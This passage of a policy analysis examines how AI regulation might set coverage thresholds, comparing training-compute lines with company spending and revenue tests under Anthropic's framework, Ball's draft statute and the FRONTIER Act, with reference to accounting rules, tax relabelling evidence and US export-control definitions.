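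So far the public count has fallen well short of these projections. CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 in May 2026, and about eighteen above 10^25, fewer than on Epoch's own list a year earlier. The later count presumably leaves out many of the guesses. Developers may also have become more secretive, or may be using their computing power for something other than larger training runs. Secrecy probably explains much of the shortfall, because estimates now commonly put the leading models at around 10^27. If so, Epoch's count reflects what companies publish more than how many models a law would cover.

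Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, if 2025 trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much training compute as the largest of 2025. Grok-3, the first known model trained with more than 10^26 operations, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. A training run 1,000 times larger would use 4,600 times the American threshold of 10^26.

A regulator could instead set the threshold as a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run. Epoch's median projection for 2030 has 235 models above 10^26 FLOP, but only 11 notable models that year using more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. A small office could manage a list of 11. But developers don't publish the size of their largest runs, and a company could fall outside the rule because a rival trained a bigger model, as can happen under the relative definitions of "frontier".

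### How a fixed line ages

More models cross a fixed compute line each year, but better methods also let developers reach a given ability with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a set level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months.

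If the compute needed for an ability halves every eight months, an ability that takes C operations today will take C × 2^(−t/8) after t months. Biden's order came out in October 2023, about 38 months before December 2026, which allows for 4.75 halvings, or a 27-fold reduction. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP when the order appeared should now take about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's line. The figure is 1.5 × 10^25 at the slow end of the interval and 5 × 10^23 at the fast end.

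This calculation is rough, and the halving time may vary with model size. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual improvements in small models and could account for less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023, while the earlier estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain. Much of the rest came from changes that help more at larger scale, above all the move to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Progress in small models has therefore been much slower than the eight-month figure suggests, and a regulator who relied on that figure to lower a line by a factor of 27 might lower it too far.

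Other evidence still suggests that old abilities soon require much less compute. Epoch AI found in 2025 that it took less than a year for frontier abilities to reach open models that run on a personal computer. The California report listed DeepSeek's R1 as a frontier model as of March 2025, yet the training run behind it used about a third of the compute set by the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

A fixed line can thus become over-inclusive and under-inclusive at once, which LawAI calls "truly unfortunate, but entirely plausible". To keep covering models with the abilities that worried officials in 2023, a regulator would lower the 10^26 line to around 4 × 10^24, which would bring in the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section. To keep covering only the leading few models, it would raise the line to 10^27 or beyond. The regulator has to choose between these aims before it can update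 the line, and it can't settle that choice by measurement.

### Is 10^25 still the frontier?

Much of the argument over Anthropic's draft federal bill in October 2026 is about that choice. On 17 October David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked on X whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument on 30 November that the threshold is about a hundred times below the leading models, which are at roughly 10^27 FLOP, and that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

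Anthropic (2026) had published the terms in June, in a proposed framework that would cover a developer only if it builds models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft bill translated the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026). The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) counted five companies that currently meet both conditions: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

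Sacks is right about the number. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train, and nobody would now call it a frontier model. But the framework doesn't cover a start-up that trains a model with that much compute unless the company also has very large revenue or a very large research budget. The framework therefore seems to cover far fewer companies than "most of Silicon Valley".

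His word "eventually" makes the objection stronger. Anthropic would adjust the revenue figure for inflation and have an agency review the criteria every year, but if nobody raises the compute figure, nearly every sizable AI company will eventually pass it. Only the money conditions will then determine which companies qualify. Some successful software companies that have trained one moderately large model could qualify without doing anything that resembles frontier research.

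Anthropic supports a low line because it aims to cover dangerous models, rather than only those trained with the most compute. The framework says that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense. By the eight-month rule, training a model with 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 gives about the same capability as 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP would have given in October 2023, which is more than any developer had used for a model by then. A model trained with a hundredth of the compute of the leading models can therefore be more capable than any that existed when lawmakers first drew these lines. Evaluators would have to determine whether such a model could help to cause a catastrophe, because the FLOP count doesn't show this.

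### Research that the count leaves out

All of these lines apply to the training of particular models, which accounts for a small part of research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at different scales, synthetic data, basic research and other work.

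Epoch AI combined press reports of OpenAI's total computing costs with its own estimates of what the released models cost to train. Both figures are uncertain, and Epoch AI had to match spending in 2024 to models released from the second quarter of that year through the first quarter of 2025. Still, the final training runs would have to cost several times more than estimated to make up most of the budget. Epoch AI has since found the same pattern at other laboratories.

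If the 400-billion-parameter model took a tenth of its developer's spending on research computing, and operations are proportional to spending, the other nine tenths come to about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than eight times the American threshold. Almost none of that counts towards the model's total, because it was used for separate, mostly small runs.

This is a smaller problem for a rule about developers than for a rule about research projects. A laboratory that can afford so many experiments will usually train at least one model above the line, and California's duties then apply to the laboratory. The count therefore identifies the right company, even though it misses most of the company's work. But it does not identify a laboratory that develops methods without ever training a very large model, or a rival that learns which methods work and repeats them at a fraction of the original cost.

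Even a leading laboratory's main product may fall below the line. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each earlier generation of GPT, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. A low-precision estimate puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If that is about right, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, used too little compute to be a frontier model under SB 53. Epoch expects GPT-6 to have returned to the old trend, so the drop may have been temporary. But it happened at the largest AI company, with no sign that OpenAI was trying to avoid a rule.

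### Staying below the line

A company that did want to avoid a rule could use any of four techniques that Ansari lists from a paper by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using more computing when the model answers. The first three rely on computing that someone has already done. The table groups them together and adds distillation and the division of work between companies.

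| Way of staying below | Rule that answers it | Where such a rule exists |
|---|---|---|
| Building on an existing model | Add the earlier model's training compute to the total | California, New York and Illinois |
| Distillation | Cover models trained on the outputs of a covered model | New York, until March 2026 |
| More computing per answer | Test what the model can do, whatever its training compute | The EU, where the Commission can designate a model below the line |
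| Dividing work between related companies | Treat companies under common control as one | California, but only for revenue |

Distillation is the hardest of these to address by counting compute. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens and a developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the tokens takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP and training on them takes 1.2 × 10^23. Even if a rule counts both, the total is 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the compute used to train the large model and well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The small model will be less capable than the large one, but it may have much of the ability that concerned the regulator.

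A rule therefore has to refer to the large model directly, as New York's did before amendments removed the clause. But such a rule covers ordinary work too. A retailer that trains a small customer-service model on a frontier model's answers has also distilled the frontier model, so the legislature would need another condition, such as a minimum cost or a test of general ability, to exclude the retailer.

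A training-compute threshold doesn't count the compute a model uses at inference, even when that use is heavy. Ansari reviewed the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and the British code of practice and found that none of them addresses it. He suggests that an ability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts or reasons at length. He gives no experiment to support this ratio, and it surely varies by task. Repeated attempts help most when a program can check which attempt is right, as in mathematics and much of programming.

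It also uses more compute overall if the developer has many users. In Ansari's example, the developer saves 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP in training. If each answer then takes 10^17 operations instead of about 10^14, the extra operations cancel that saving after roughly a billion answers. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, so its developer does better to train the larger model and accept the rule. A laboratory that uses the model only for its own research might never need a billion answers, so staying below the line could save it compute even if no law existed. A regulator who watched only training runs would have no reason to look at that laboratory.

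## Drawing the line by company spending and revenue

An entity test uses a fact about the company, such as its research budget or revenue, to decide whether a rule applies. A test based on spending can cover a laboratory that does a year of small experiments without training any model above a compute threshold, because those experiments still cost money.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by policy analyst Dean Ball and legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, makes a detailed case for such a test. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper. He and Ramakrishnan want rules that cover the few large companies at the frontier and anything those companies do that could be dangerous.

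### Why regulate developers instead of models

Part of their case is that compute is hard to define in law. A legislature has to decide whether to count a training run that fails and restarts, or a technique the developer tries and abandons. If models one day keep learning while customers use them, it must also decide when training ends. Two states could answer differently, so the law could cover a model in one state but not in the other. A legislature could instead base the law on dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

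Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if a capable agent lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model has it.

For a rule about research, the stronger argument may be that a budget includes the experiments, which use most of a laboratory's research computing.

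Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so many of a bank's duties depend on its size. American regulators instead approve drugs one product at a time, which works because development is slow and a pill doesn't become riskier after it leaves the factory. The bank comparison fits a chatbot that its developer hosts and keeps changing. It fits less well once a developer has published a model's parameters for anyone to download, because better management at the company can no longer make those copies safer.

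An entity test also avoids the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. The developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found in the models it is training, storing or running.

The paper's sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. They also suggest variants, such as counting only spending on computing, or requiring both a large budget and a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

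### Small teams, rich companies and state laboratories

A spending threshold misses a small team with a very good method. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this objection. They write that entity-based rules may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, although the largest laboratories would still need such rules. They admit that they have no very good answer for the other developers.

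The problem is likely to grow. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that takes $1 billion of computing today will take about $44 million in three years. That rate is uncertain. A follower also avoids the cost of the leader's failed experiments, and automated research could lower costs further. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that automated research would make training compute a worse guide to ability. It could also make spending a worse guide if AI agents replace hundreds of highly paid researchers.

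The opposite error is to cover a rich company whose work is harmless. A bank might spend $1 billion on fraud detection, and a carmaker might spend more on driving software. Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude both by counting only research that aims at broad, human-like ability. This seems right, but it puts a content test inside the entity test, because officials must judge what the research aims at as well as whether spending on it reaches $1 billion.

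No revenue test covers a state-backed laboratory with no customers. A spending test should cover it, but only if its spending appears in its accounts. If a government gives the laboratory free time on a national supercomputer, the accounts could show little except salaries. A legislature could address this by counting donated computing at market rates. But a foreign state's laboratory can ignore a domestic statute, whatever test the statute uses.

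Companies might also divide their research among subsidiaries so that none of them reaches the line. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, in areas such as bankruptcy, labour law and banking. They add that so few companies are near the frontier that splitting up research this way would be obvious. That is probably true of the largest five or ten, but it is less clear for a company that officials have never had reason to examine.

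### Two drafts compared

Ball (2025) also wrote a draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. Its main spending test determines who must publish a safety framework. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, contains a similar test. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill with four colleagues in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

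The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers, and each higher tier also carries the duties of those below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan. Any developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents. A "large" developer must also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly audit. A "very large" developer must also hire a licensed outside body to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

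| | Ball's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Work that counts | Frontier AI R&D, defined by its aim | AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation |
| Link between the money and the work | "Predominantly attributable" | "Attributable" |
| Accounting | Spending recognised under US accounting rules | Any amount paid or incurred, however the company books it |
| Spending over 36 months | $1 billion | $1 billion (large) or $10 billion (very large) |
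| Revenue over 36 months | No condition | Above $50 million (large) or $5 billion (very large) |
| Training compute | No condition | At least one model above 10^26 FLOP |

Both drafts use the figure of $1 billion but count different things. Ball counts only spending on frontier AI research and development, including data, staff and contractors but not general overhead. He defines this research as activity intended to develop or train advanced models on extensive and diverse data. Its "express or foreseeable aim" must be a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, solve problems across multiple domains, and show adaptability or reasoning at least comparable to typical human cognition.

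Because the definition includes the word "foreseeable", a company can't escape it just by writing a modest purpose into its project plan. The hospital software firm would clearly be outside the definition, because its model only has to write discharge letters. A coding model is harder to classify. Its developer may want only a better programming tool, but training on programming problems could foreseeably improve the model's reasoning in other subjects. Somebody would have to decide whether the work counts before adding up the payroll. Accountants usually sort costs by department, contract or project, and most would need a machine-learning researcher's help to sort them by foreseeable effect.

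The word "predominantly" in Ball's draft could also create a loophole. Suppose a company pays $500 million for a computing cluster and uses it for frontier research 60% of the time. On a natural reading, the whole $500 million counts, but none of it would count if the share fell to 40%. A company near the line could therefore remove a large sum from its total by moving some customer traffic onto the cluster. The FRONTIER Act uses "attributable" without "predominantly", which suggests dividing the cost, so that $300 million would count at 60% and $200 million at 40%.

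The FRONTIER Act counts a company's AI spending regardless of its aim. It takes its definition of AI from an existing statute, which is broad enough to include spam filters, so a company that has trained one very large model must add up its spending on every kind of AI. In the sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, described coverage as tied to "substantial AI research and development investments". The bill's text is broader, since it also counts spending on routine fine-tuning and on guarding a model against theft.

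Much safety spending counts towards the FRONTIER Act's tiers as well. The list doesn't include the word "safety", but testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon is evaluation, and teaching it to refuse is training or fine-tuning. A company that has spent $9.9 billion over 36 months and then adds $150 million of safety tests would enter the top tier, if its revenue is high enough. Few companies will be that close to the line, but those that are would have an incentive to spend less on safety. Congress could remove that incentive by excluding security and evaluation, although companies would then gain by describing other work as safety. Under Ball's draft, most safety tests probably don't count, because they aren't meant to make a model more capable.

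Both drafts add the spending of affiliates, meaning related companies. Ball treats 25% of the votes as control. If one investor holds 25% of the votes in two laboratories that each spend $600 million, the laboratories are under common control, and their combined spending puts both over the line. The FRONTIER Act sets no percentage and refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. That looks like a drafting mistake. A court might interpret the Act to include such a subsidiary anyway, but it would be simpler for Congress to correct the wording.

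The drafts also differ in how soon they apply to a growing company. Suppose either one is in force and a company passes $1 billion in February 2027. The FRONTIER Act measures spending on the first day of each month and gives the company 90 days, so its main duties start around the end of May. Ball's draft gives 120 days from when the threshold is first recognised in audited financial statements. If the auditors sign the 2027 accounts in March 2028, the company has until July 2028 to publish its framework, by which time it could have developed and replaced an entire generation of models.

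### One budget, two answers

Halden is an invented software company that sells payroll and tax programs. Over 36 months it trained one general-purpose model with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP and spent $1.75 billion in all.

| Spending, in millions of dollars | Total | Counts under Ball's draft | Counts under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| General training, with experiments and researchers | 700 | 700 | 700 |
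| Fine-tuning for payroll and tax products | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Security and evaluation | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Data centres | 500 | 30 | 50 |
| Overhead | 230 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,750 | 730 | 1,070 |

Halden bought its data centres at the start of the period and uses them for training a tenth of the time. The rest of the time they serve customers, a use that neither draft counts. The FRONTIER Act counts a tenth of the purchase price, or $50 million, whether or not Halden has recorded it as an expense. Ordinary accounting would spread the price over the equipment's life. If the equipment lasts five years, Halden has recorded $300 million so far, and a tenth of that is $30 million. A strict reading of "predominantly" would reduce the $30 million to zero.

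Halden is a large frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act but falls $270 million short of the line in Ball's draft. The payroll and tax work accounts for most of the difference. Without security and evaluation, Halden's total under the FRONTIER Act would be $950 million and it would stay in the lowest tier.

The result reverses for a company that only does research. Suppose a second laboratory spends $1.1 billion on general training over the same period and sells nothing. It exceeds the threshold in Ball's draft. Under the FRONTIER Act, it can't be a large developer because it has no revenue, so it doesn't have to publish a framework or be audited. If its models stay below 10^26 FLOP, the Act doesn't apply to it at all. For a rule meant to cover frontier research, excluding this laboratory seems a worse mistake than including Halden.

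### Revenue as the test

California's SB 53 separates large frontier developers from others by revenue alone. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. One with $450 million, including affiliates' revenue, avoids the stricter duties. Auditors already check revenue, and the threshold protects small firms well.

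Research often comes years before revenue, though. Anthropic's revenue grew from $400 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026). SB 53's duties began in 2026. Had they begun a year earlier, California would have used the 2024 figure and left one of the world's leading AI laboratories out of the large category. A year later, the company's revenue was about nine times the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's lower floor of $50 million over 36 months would have covered Anthropic in both years, if its models and spending met the other conditions.

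Revenue also depends on accounting choices. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell through cloud companies, which keep a share of what customers pay. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Anthropic records the full payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense, while OpenAI records only the part it keeps. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that US accounting rules permit both methods. If customers pay $600 million through a cloud company that keeps a fifth, the first method gives revenue of $600 million, which is over California's line, and the second gives $480 million, which is under it. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use the words "gross revenues", but a company that records only its own share could say that this is its gross revenue.

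### What accountants, tax officials and statisticians call R&D

Companies already report R&D spending, but the definitions they use serve other purposes. None of those definitions separates general-capability R&D from work on an ordinary product, so a regulator can't take the spending figure from a company's existing accounts.

Under US accounting rules, research is a planned search for new knowledge, and development turns knowledge into a plan or design for a new or significantly improved product or process. Routine changes to existing products don't count. Halden's fine-tuning for payroll and tax could qualify as development if it significantly improves the products. Companies generally expense R&D costs in the year they incur them. If equipment has other uses, they record it as an asset, and its depreciation counts as an R&D cost while researchers use it.

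International accounting rules treat research the same way, but require companies to record development costs as an asset once a project meets certain conditions, such as being technically feasible and likely to bring in money. Two laboratories with the same spending can therefore report different R&D expenses for the same year. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by counting amounts whether a company expenses, capitalises, deducts or amortises them. Ball's draft relies on US accounting rules, so companies don't have to keep a second set of accounts, but they retain whatever discretion those rules allow.

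Tax law defines research differently from accounting rules. To qualify for the US research credit, work must rely on the hard sciences, engineering or computer science, involve experimentation, and aim at a new or improved product, process or piece of software. The credit covers wages, supplies, part of what a company pays contractors, and rented computers. It excludes research abroad and the adaptation of an existing product to one customer's needs. An American laboratory can therefore count a London researcher's work on its next model as R&D in its accounts but can't claim the credit for it. Tax returns and accounts can also record the same spending in different years. From 2022, American companies had to spread their tax deductions for domestic research over five years, until Congress restored immediate deduction in 2025.

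The OECD's Frascati Manual, which national statisticians use, has the definition of R&D closest to what researchers would recognise. Its 2015 edition describes R&D as creative and systematic work that increases the stock of knowledge or devises new applications of it. The work must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and possible to transfer or reproduce. Many small experiments at an AI laboratory would easily meet these criteria. A very large training run produces the model that a regulator is worried about, but if it follows an established method, it is less certain to qualify, because the developer may already know roughly how it will turn out.

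### What the 2026 filings disclose

Before 2026, outsiders relied mostly on leaks and estimates. A company that sells shares to the American public has to publish detailed accounts, and Anthropic did so in October when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI filed its own confidentially in June.

The independent journalist Ed Zitron shared OpenAI's audited figures for 2025 with the Financial Times, which confirmed them, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). OpenAI spent $34 billion, including about $19 billion on R&D and nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing. TechSpot gives the R&D figure as $19.18 billion, up from $7.81 billion in 2024, and reports that $10.59 billion of the 2025 amount went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing. The cost of revenue,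 which includes running models for customers, was $7.5 billion.

These accounts separate research from serving reasonably well. They don't show how the R&D was split between general training and product work, but this hardly matters for OpenAI, because its R&D payments to Microsoft in 2025 alone exceed the FRONTIER Act's highest spending threshold, and its revenue of about $13 billion exceeds the highest revenue threshold.

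Anthropic's published figures are harder to use for this purpose because the company reports a broad line called compute and infrastructure, and the total alone doesn't show how much went to research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Sacra's *Anthropic*, citing an amended filing, reports $18.8 billion for the first nine months and notes that the line includes spending beyond serving customers.

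For 2025, Deutscher puts Anthropic's operating loss at $8 billion and its computing costs at more than 91% of that sum, or about $7.3 billion. Adding computing costs for the first nine months of 2026 brings the total to roughly $26 billion over 21 months. Anthropic would reach the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion line if about 38% of that total went to development, and including salaries would lower the share needed. Anthropic very probably qualifies, but an official would need internal company figures to be sure.

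A company's accounts also depend on whether it rents or buys its chips. Anthropic has mostly rented its computing, so its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). It has now started to buy some chips. A purchase is recorded first as an asset and only gradually as an expense, so a test based on recorded expenses would count the cost later than the FRONTIER Act would. The filings also list Anthropic's spending commitments, including, by Sacra's account, $69.8 billion due in the year after September 2026. A rule that covers planned spending, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample language, could use these figures, but they include capacity for serving customers as well as for research.

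A regulator could check a laboratory's figures against those of its suppliers. The newsletter writer capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, tried this with public filings and found that Anthropic's biggest computing arrangements are never listed separately. AI spending is also hard to isolate at large technology companies. Alphabet's annual report for 2024, for example, groups the development costs of its general AI models with philanthropy and shared corporate costs.

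The filings are thus most informative about companies that any sensible threshold would cover. A spending test is hardest to apply to a private company like Halden, which is near the threshold and does not have to publish its accounts. A rule would have to require such a company to report its spending to the regulator, and the company would prepare the figures knowing that they would determine whether the rule covered it.

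### Moving costs across the line

There is good evidence that companies reclassify costs when a threshold gives them a reason to. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021) examines a programme that cut the corporate tax rate from 25% to 15% for qualifying high-technology firms. To qualify from 2008, a firm had to spend at least 6% of its sales on R&D if it was small, 4% if medium-sized and 3% if large.

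The reward for crossing the line could be large. A firm in the 3% group with sales of 300 million yuan and profits of 20 million needs 9 million yuan of R&D to qualify, and would save 2 million yuan a year in tax if it did. A firm with 8 million yuan of real R&D could get that saving by relabeling 1 million yuan of other expenses as R&D.

Chen and colleagues used tax records to compare the actual distribution of R&D spending with an estimate of how it would have looked without the thresholds. More firms than estimated reported spending at or just above the minimum for their size, and fewer reported slightly less. Firms could have produced this pattern by doing more research or by relabeling other costs as R&D. Chinese accounting counts R&D as an administrative expense, so the researchers also checked firms' other administrative expenses. These dropped abruptly at the same thresholds, as they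 would if firms had relabeled costs.

They then built a model of how firms choose between real research and relabelling, fitted it to the data, and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D. The exact share depends on the model, but the drop in other expenses is visible without it. Most of the reported research was real, so the programme encouraged research as well as relabelling.

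Under an AI rule, companies would want to report less research. A laboratory with research spending near $1 billion might record experiments as customer service, put researchers in a product team, or describe a general training run as work on a coding tool. If it could relabel the same 24.2% of its research spending as something else, it could spend about $1.32 billion and report just under $1 billion. This only illustrates the scale, because the Chinese figure comes from many firms that stood to gain a tax cut, and an AI regulator would have far fewer companies to check.

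Companies also change their actual operations to stay small. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US regulators repeatedly delayed costly rules on internal controls for companies whose outside shareholders held less than $75 million in shares. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that companies with this exemption invested less than comparable firms, paid out more cash to shareholders and released more bad news. An AI company trying to stay small could cut whichever part of its budget it would miss least. Under the FRONTIER Act that might be evaluation, since spending on safety testing counts as much as spending on training.

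An American AI regulator would have one advantage over the Chinese tax office, because the research tax credit rewards companies for reporting more R&D while the AI rule would reward them for reporting less. A company that claims $1.2 billion of qualifying research for tax purposes but reports $900 million to the AI regulator may have a good explanation, such as work on narrow products that Ball's draft excludes. If Congress gave the regulator access to the tax claim, it could ask the company to explain the difference project by project. The difference would be much harder to explain under the FRONTIER Act, which also counts product work.

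## What export control law offers

A spending test works only if somebody can decide which research counts. Export officials have answered similar questions for decades, because American export rules cover technical knowledge as well as goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers most of these rules and keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. Exporters need a licence to send a listed item to certain countries, but usually don't need one for an unlisted item.

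### Development, production and use

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item. This information can be a blueprint, a formula or a conversation. "Development" covers every stage before serial production, such as design research and prototypes. "Production" covers manufacture, assembly, inspection and testing. "Use" covers operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing.

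These categories suit a jet engine better than an AI model. Small experiments and network design are plainly development. But a developer can copy a finished model at almost no cost, so AI has nothing like serial production. The main training run could therefore be either the last stage of development or all of production. Instructions for running a model cover its operation and installation, but nobody overhauls or refurbishes a model.

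A bigger difficulty is that the categories describe the stage of the work, not its aim. A team that devises a new way to improve a model's reasoning is doing development, and so is the hospital software firm when it designs its letter-writing tool. Export law uses its list to separate such cases, since development technology needs a licence only if the item being developed is on the list. Without a listed item, "development" covers both general-capability R&D and applied work.

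A note to another definition, "specially designed", comes closer to what an AI regulator needs. A product in production still counts as in production if engineers only make it more reliable, cut its cost or add features. A new version counts as in development if it changes the product's "basic performance or capability". This could separate routine updates of a model from work on a more capable one. However, half of general-capability R&D is making the same ability cheaper, so a regulator who borrowed the note would have to remove cost reduction from its list of routine changes.

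### What "required" means

Many entries on the export control list cover only technology that is "required" for an item, meaning the technology "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance. The current wording of this definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. The export rules give the example of a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Methods A, B and C together get a manufacturer to 399 megahertz, and adding D and E takes the product past 400, so only D and E are "required".

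The Bureau of Industry and Security uses a garage door opener to explain "peculiarly responsible." Like a remote detonator, the opener sends a coded signal to another device. But its range is short and its coding is simple, so it lacks the properties that make the controlled equipment suitable for setting off explosives. A device with a longer range and signals specific to blasting caps would have those properties.

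AI methods are harder to separate. Suppose a rule covers models that score at least 80 on a test of general ability. A basic model scores 70, and each new method adds three points. With four methods the model scores 82, and it would fall to 79 without any one of them, so all four seem to be required. With a fifth method it scores 85 and would still reach 82 without any one of them, so none seems to be required. Learning another method has reduced the number of required methods from four to zero. Developers can also often replace a method with more computing power, so it is even harder to call any single method responsible.

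### Published work and fundamental research

The export rules don't apply to technology that is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, for instance in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. They also exclude a manuscript that an author sends to a journal intending it to become public if accepted.

A related exclusion covers the results of fundamental research. Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics that is ordinarily published and shared broadly. The researchers must intend to publish and must have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A sponsor may check a university's paper for the sponsor's own trade secrets without ending the exclusion. Companies can also use the exclusion if their researchers are free to publish, but the leading AI laboratories now publish little about how they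 train their best models.

The same experiment can therefore be inside or outside the rules. The exclusion covers the results of a university group that tests a new reinforcement-learning method and plans to post the paper online, but not those of a company that runs an identical experiment and keeps the results secret.

Export control law has good reason to exclude published information, because controls can keep a secret from leaving the country but can do little about information that is already public. Restricting publication would also raise free-speech problems. But the exclusion is backwards for a rule about what research achieves, because every laboratory in the world can use a published method. If a domestic regulator copied the exclusion, a laboratory could escape oversight by publishing a powerful method, which might be the most dangerous thing it could do with it.

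The export rules separately define "basic scientific research" as work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". A study of how networks learn grammar would fit, but an experiment to help a company choose the size of its next model would not, even if both produced much the same graph. This definition would probably make a better exemption for AI, but it has the same weakness as the EU's exemption for scientific models, because it depends on the researchers' aim.

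### When a conversation is an export

Telling a foreign national about controlled technology can count as an export, known as a deemed export, even if both people are in the United States. The destination is the listener's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. US permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum don't count as foreign nationals under this rule.

Suppose a researcher at a Californian laboratory explains an unpublished training method to a visitor from China. The method is technology, since it is information for developing a model. It is also a trade secret, so neither exclusion applies, and the explanation is an export to China. But the list has no entry for methods of training general-purpose models, so the laboratory usually needs no licence. (It might need one if it knew that the visitor worked for a military or sanctioned organisation.)

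If BIS did list the method, the laboratory would need a licence to share it with the visitor, but not with an American or a Chinese citizen who has US permanent residence. That distinction makes sense for a rule meant to keep knowledge from a foreign government, but a regulator concerned with what models can do would care about the method regardless of who knew it.

### The control on model weights

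Since 2025 the US government has applied or tried to apply three rules that define AI work more directly.

| Rule | What it restricts | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-weight control | Exports of the parameters of closed models | 10^26 operations or more | Never enforced, and removed on 19 November 2026 |
| Outbound investment rule | American investment in Chinese AI developers | Above 10^23 operations for notification, above 10^25 for a ban | In force since January 2025, with new regulations due by March 2027 |
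| Remote access rule | Advanced chips for data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries | Above 12 million units of processing performance | In force since 19 November 2026 |

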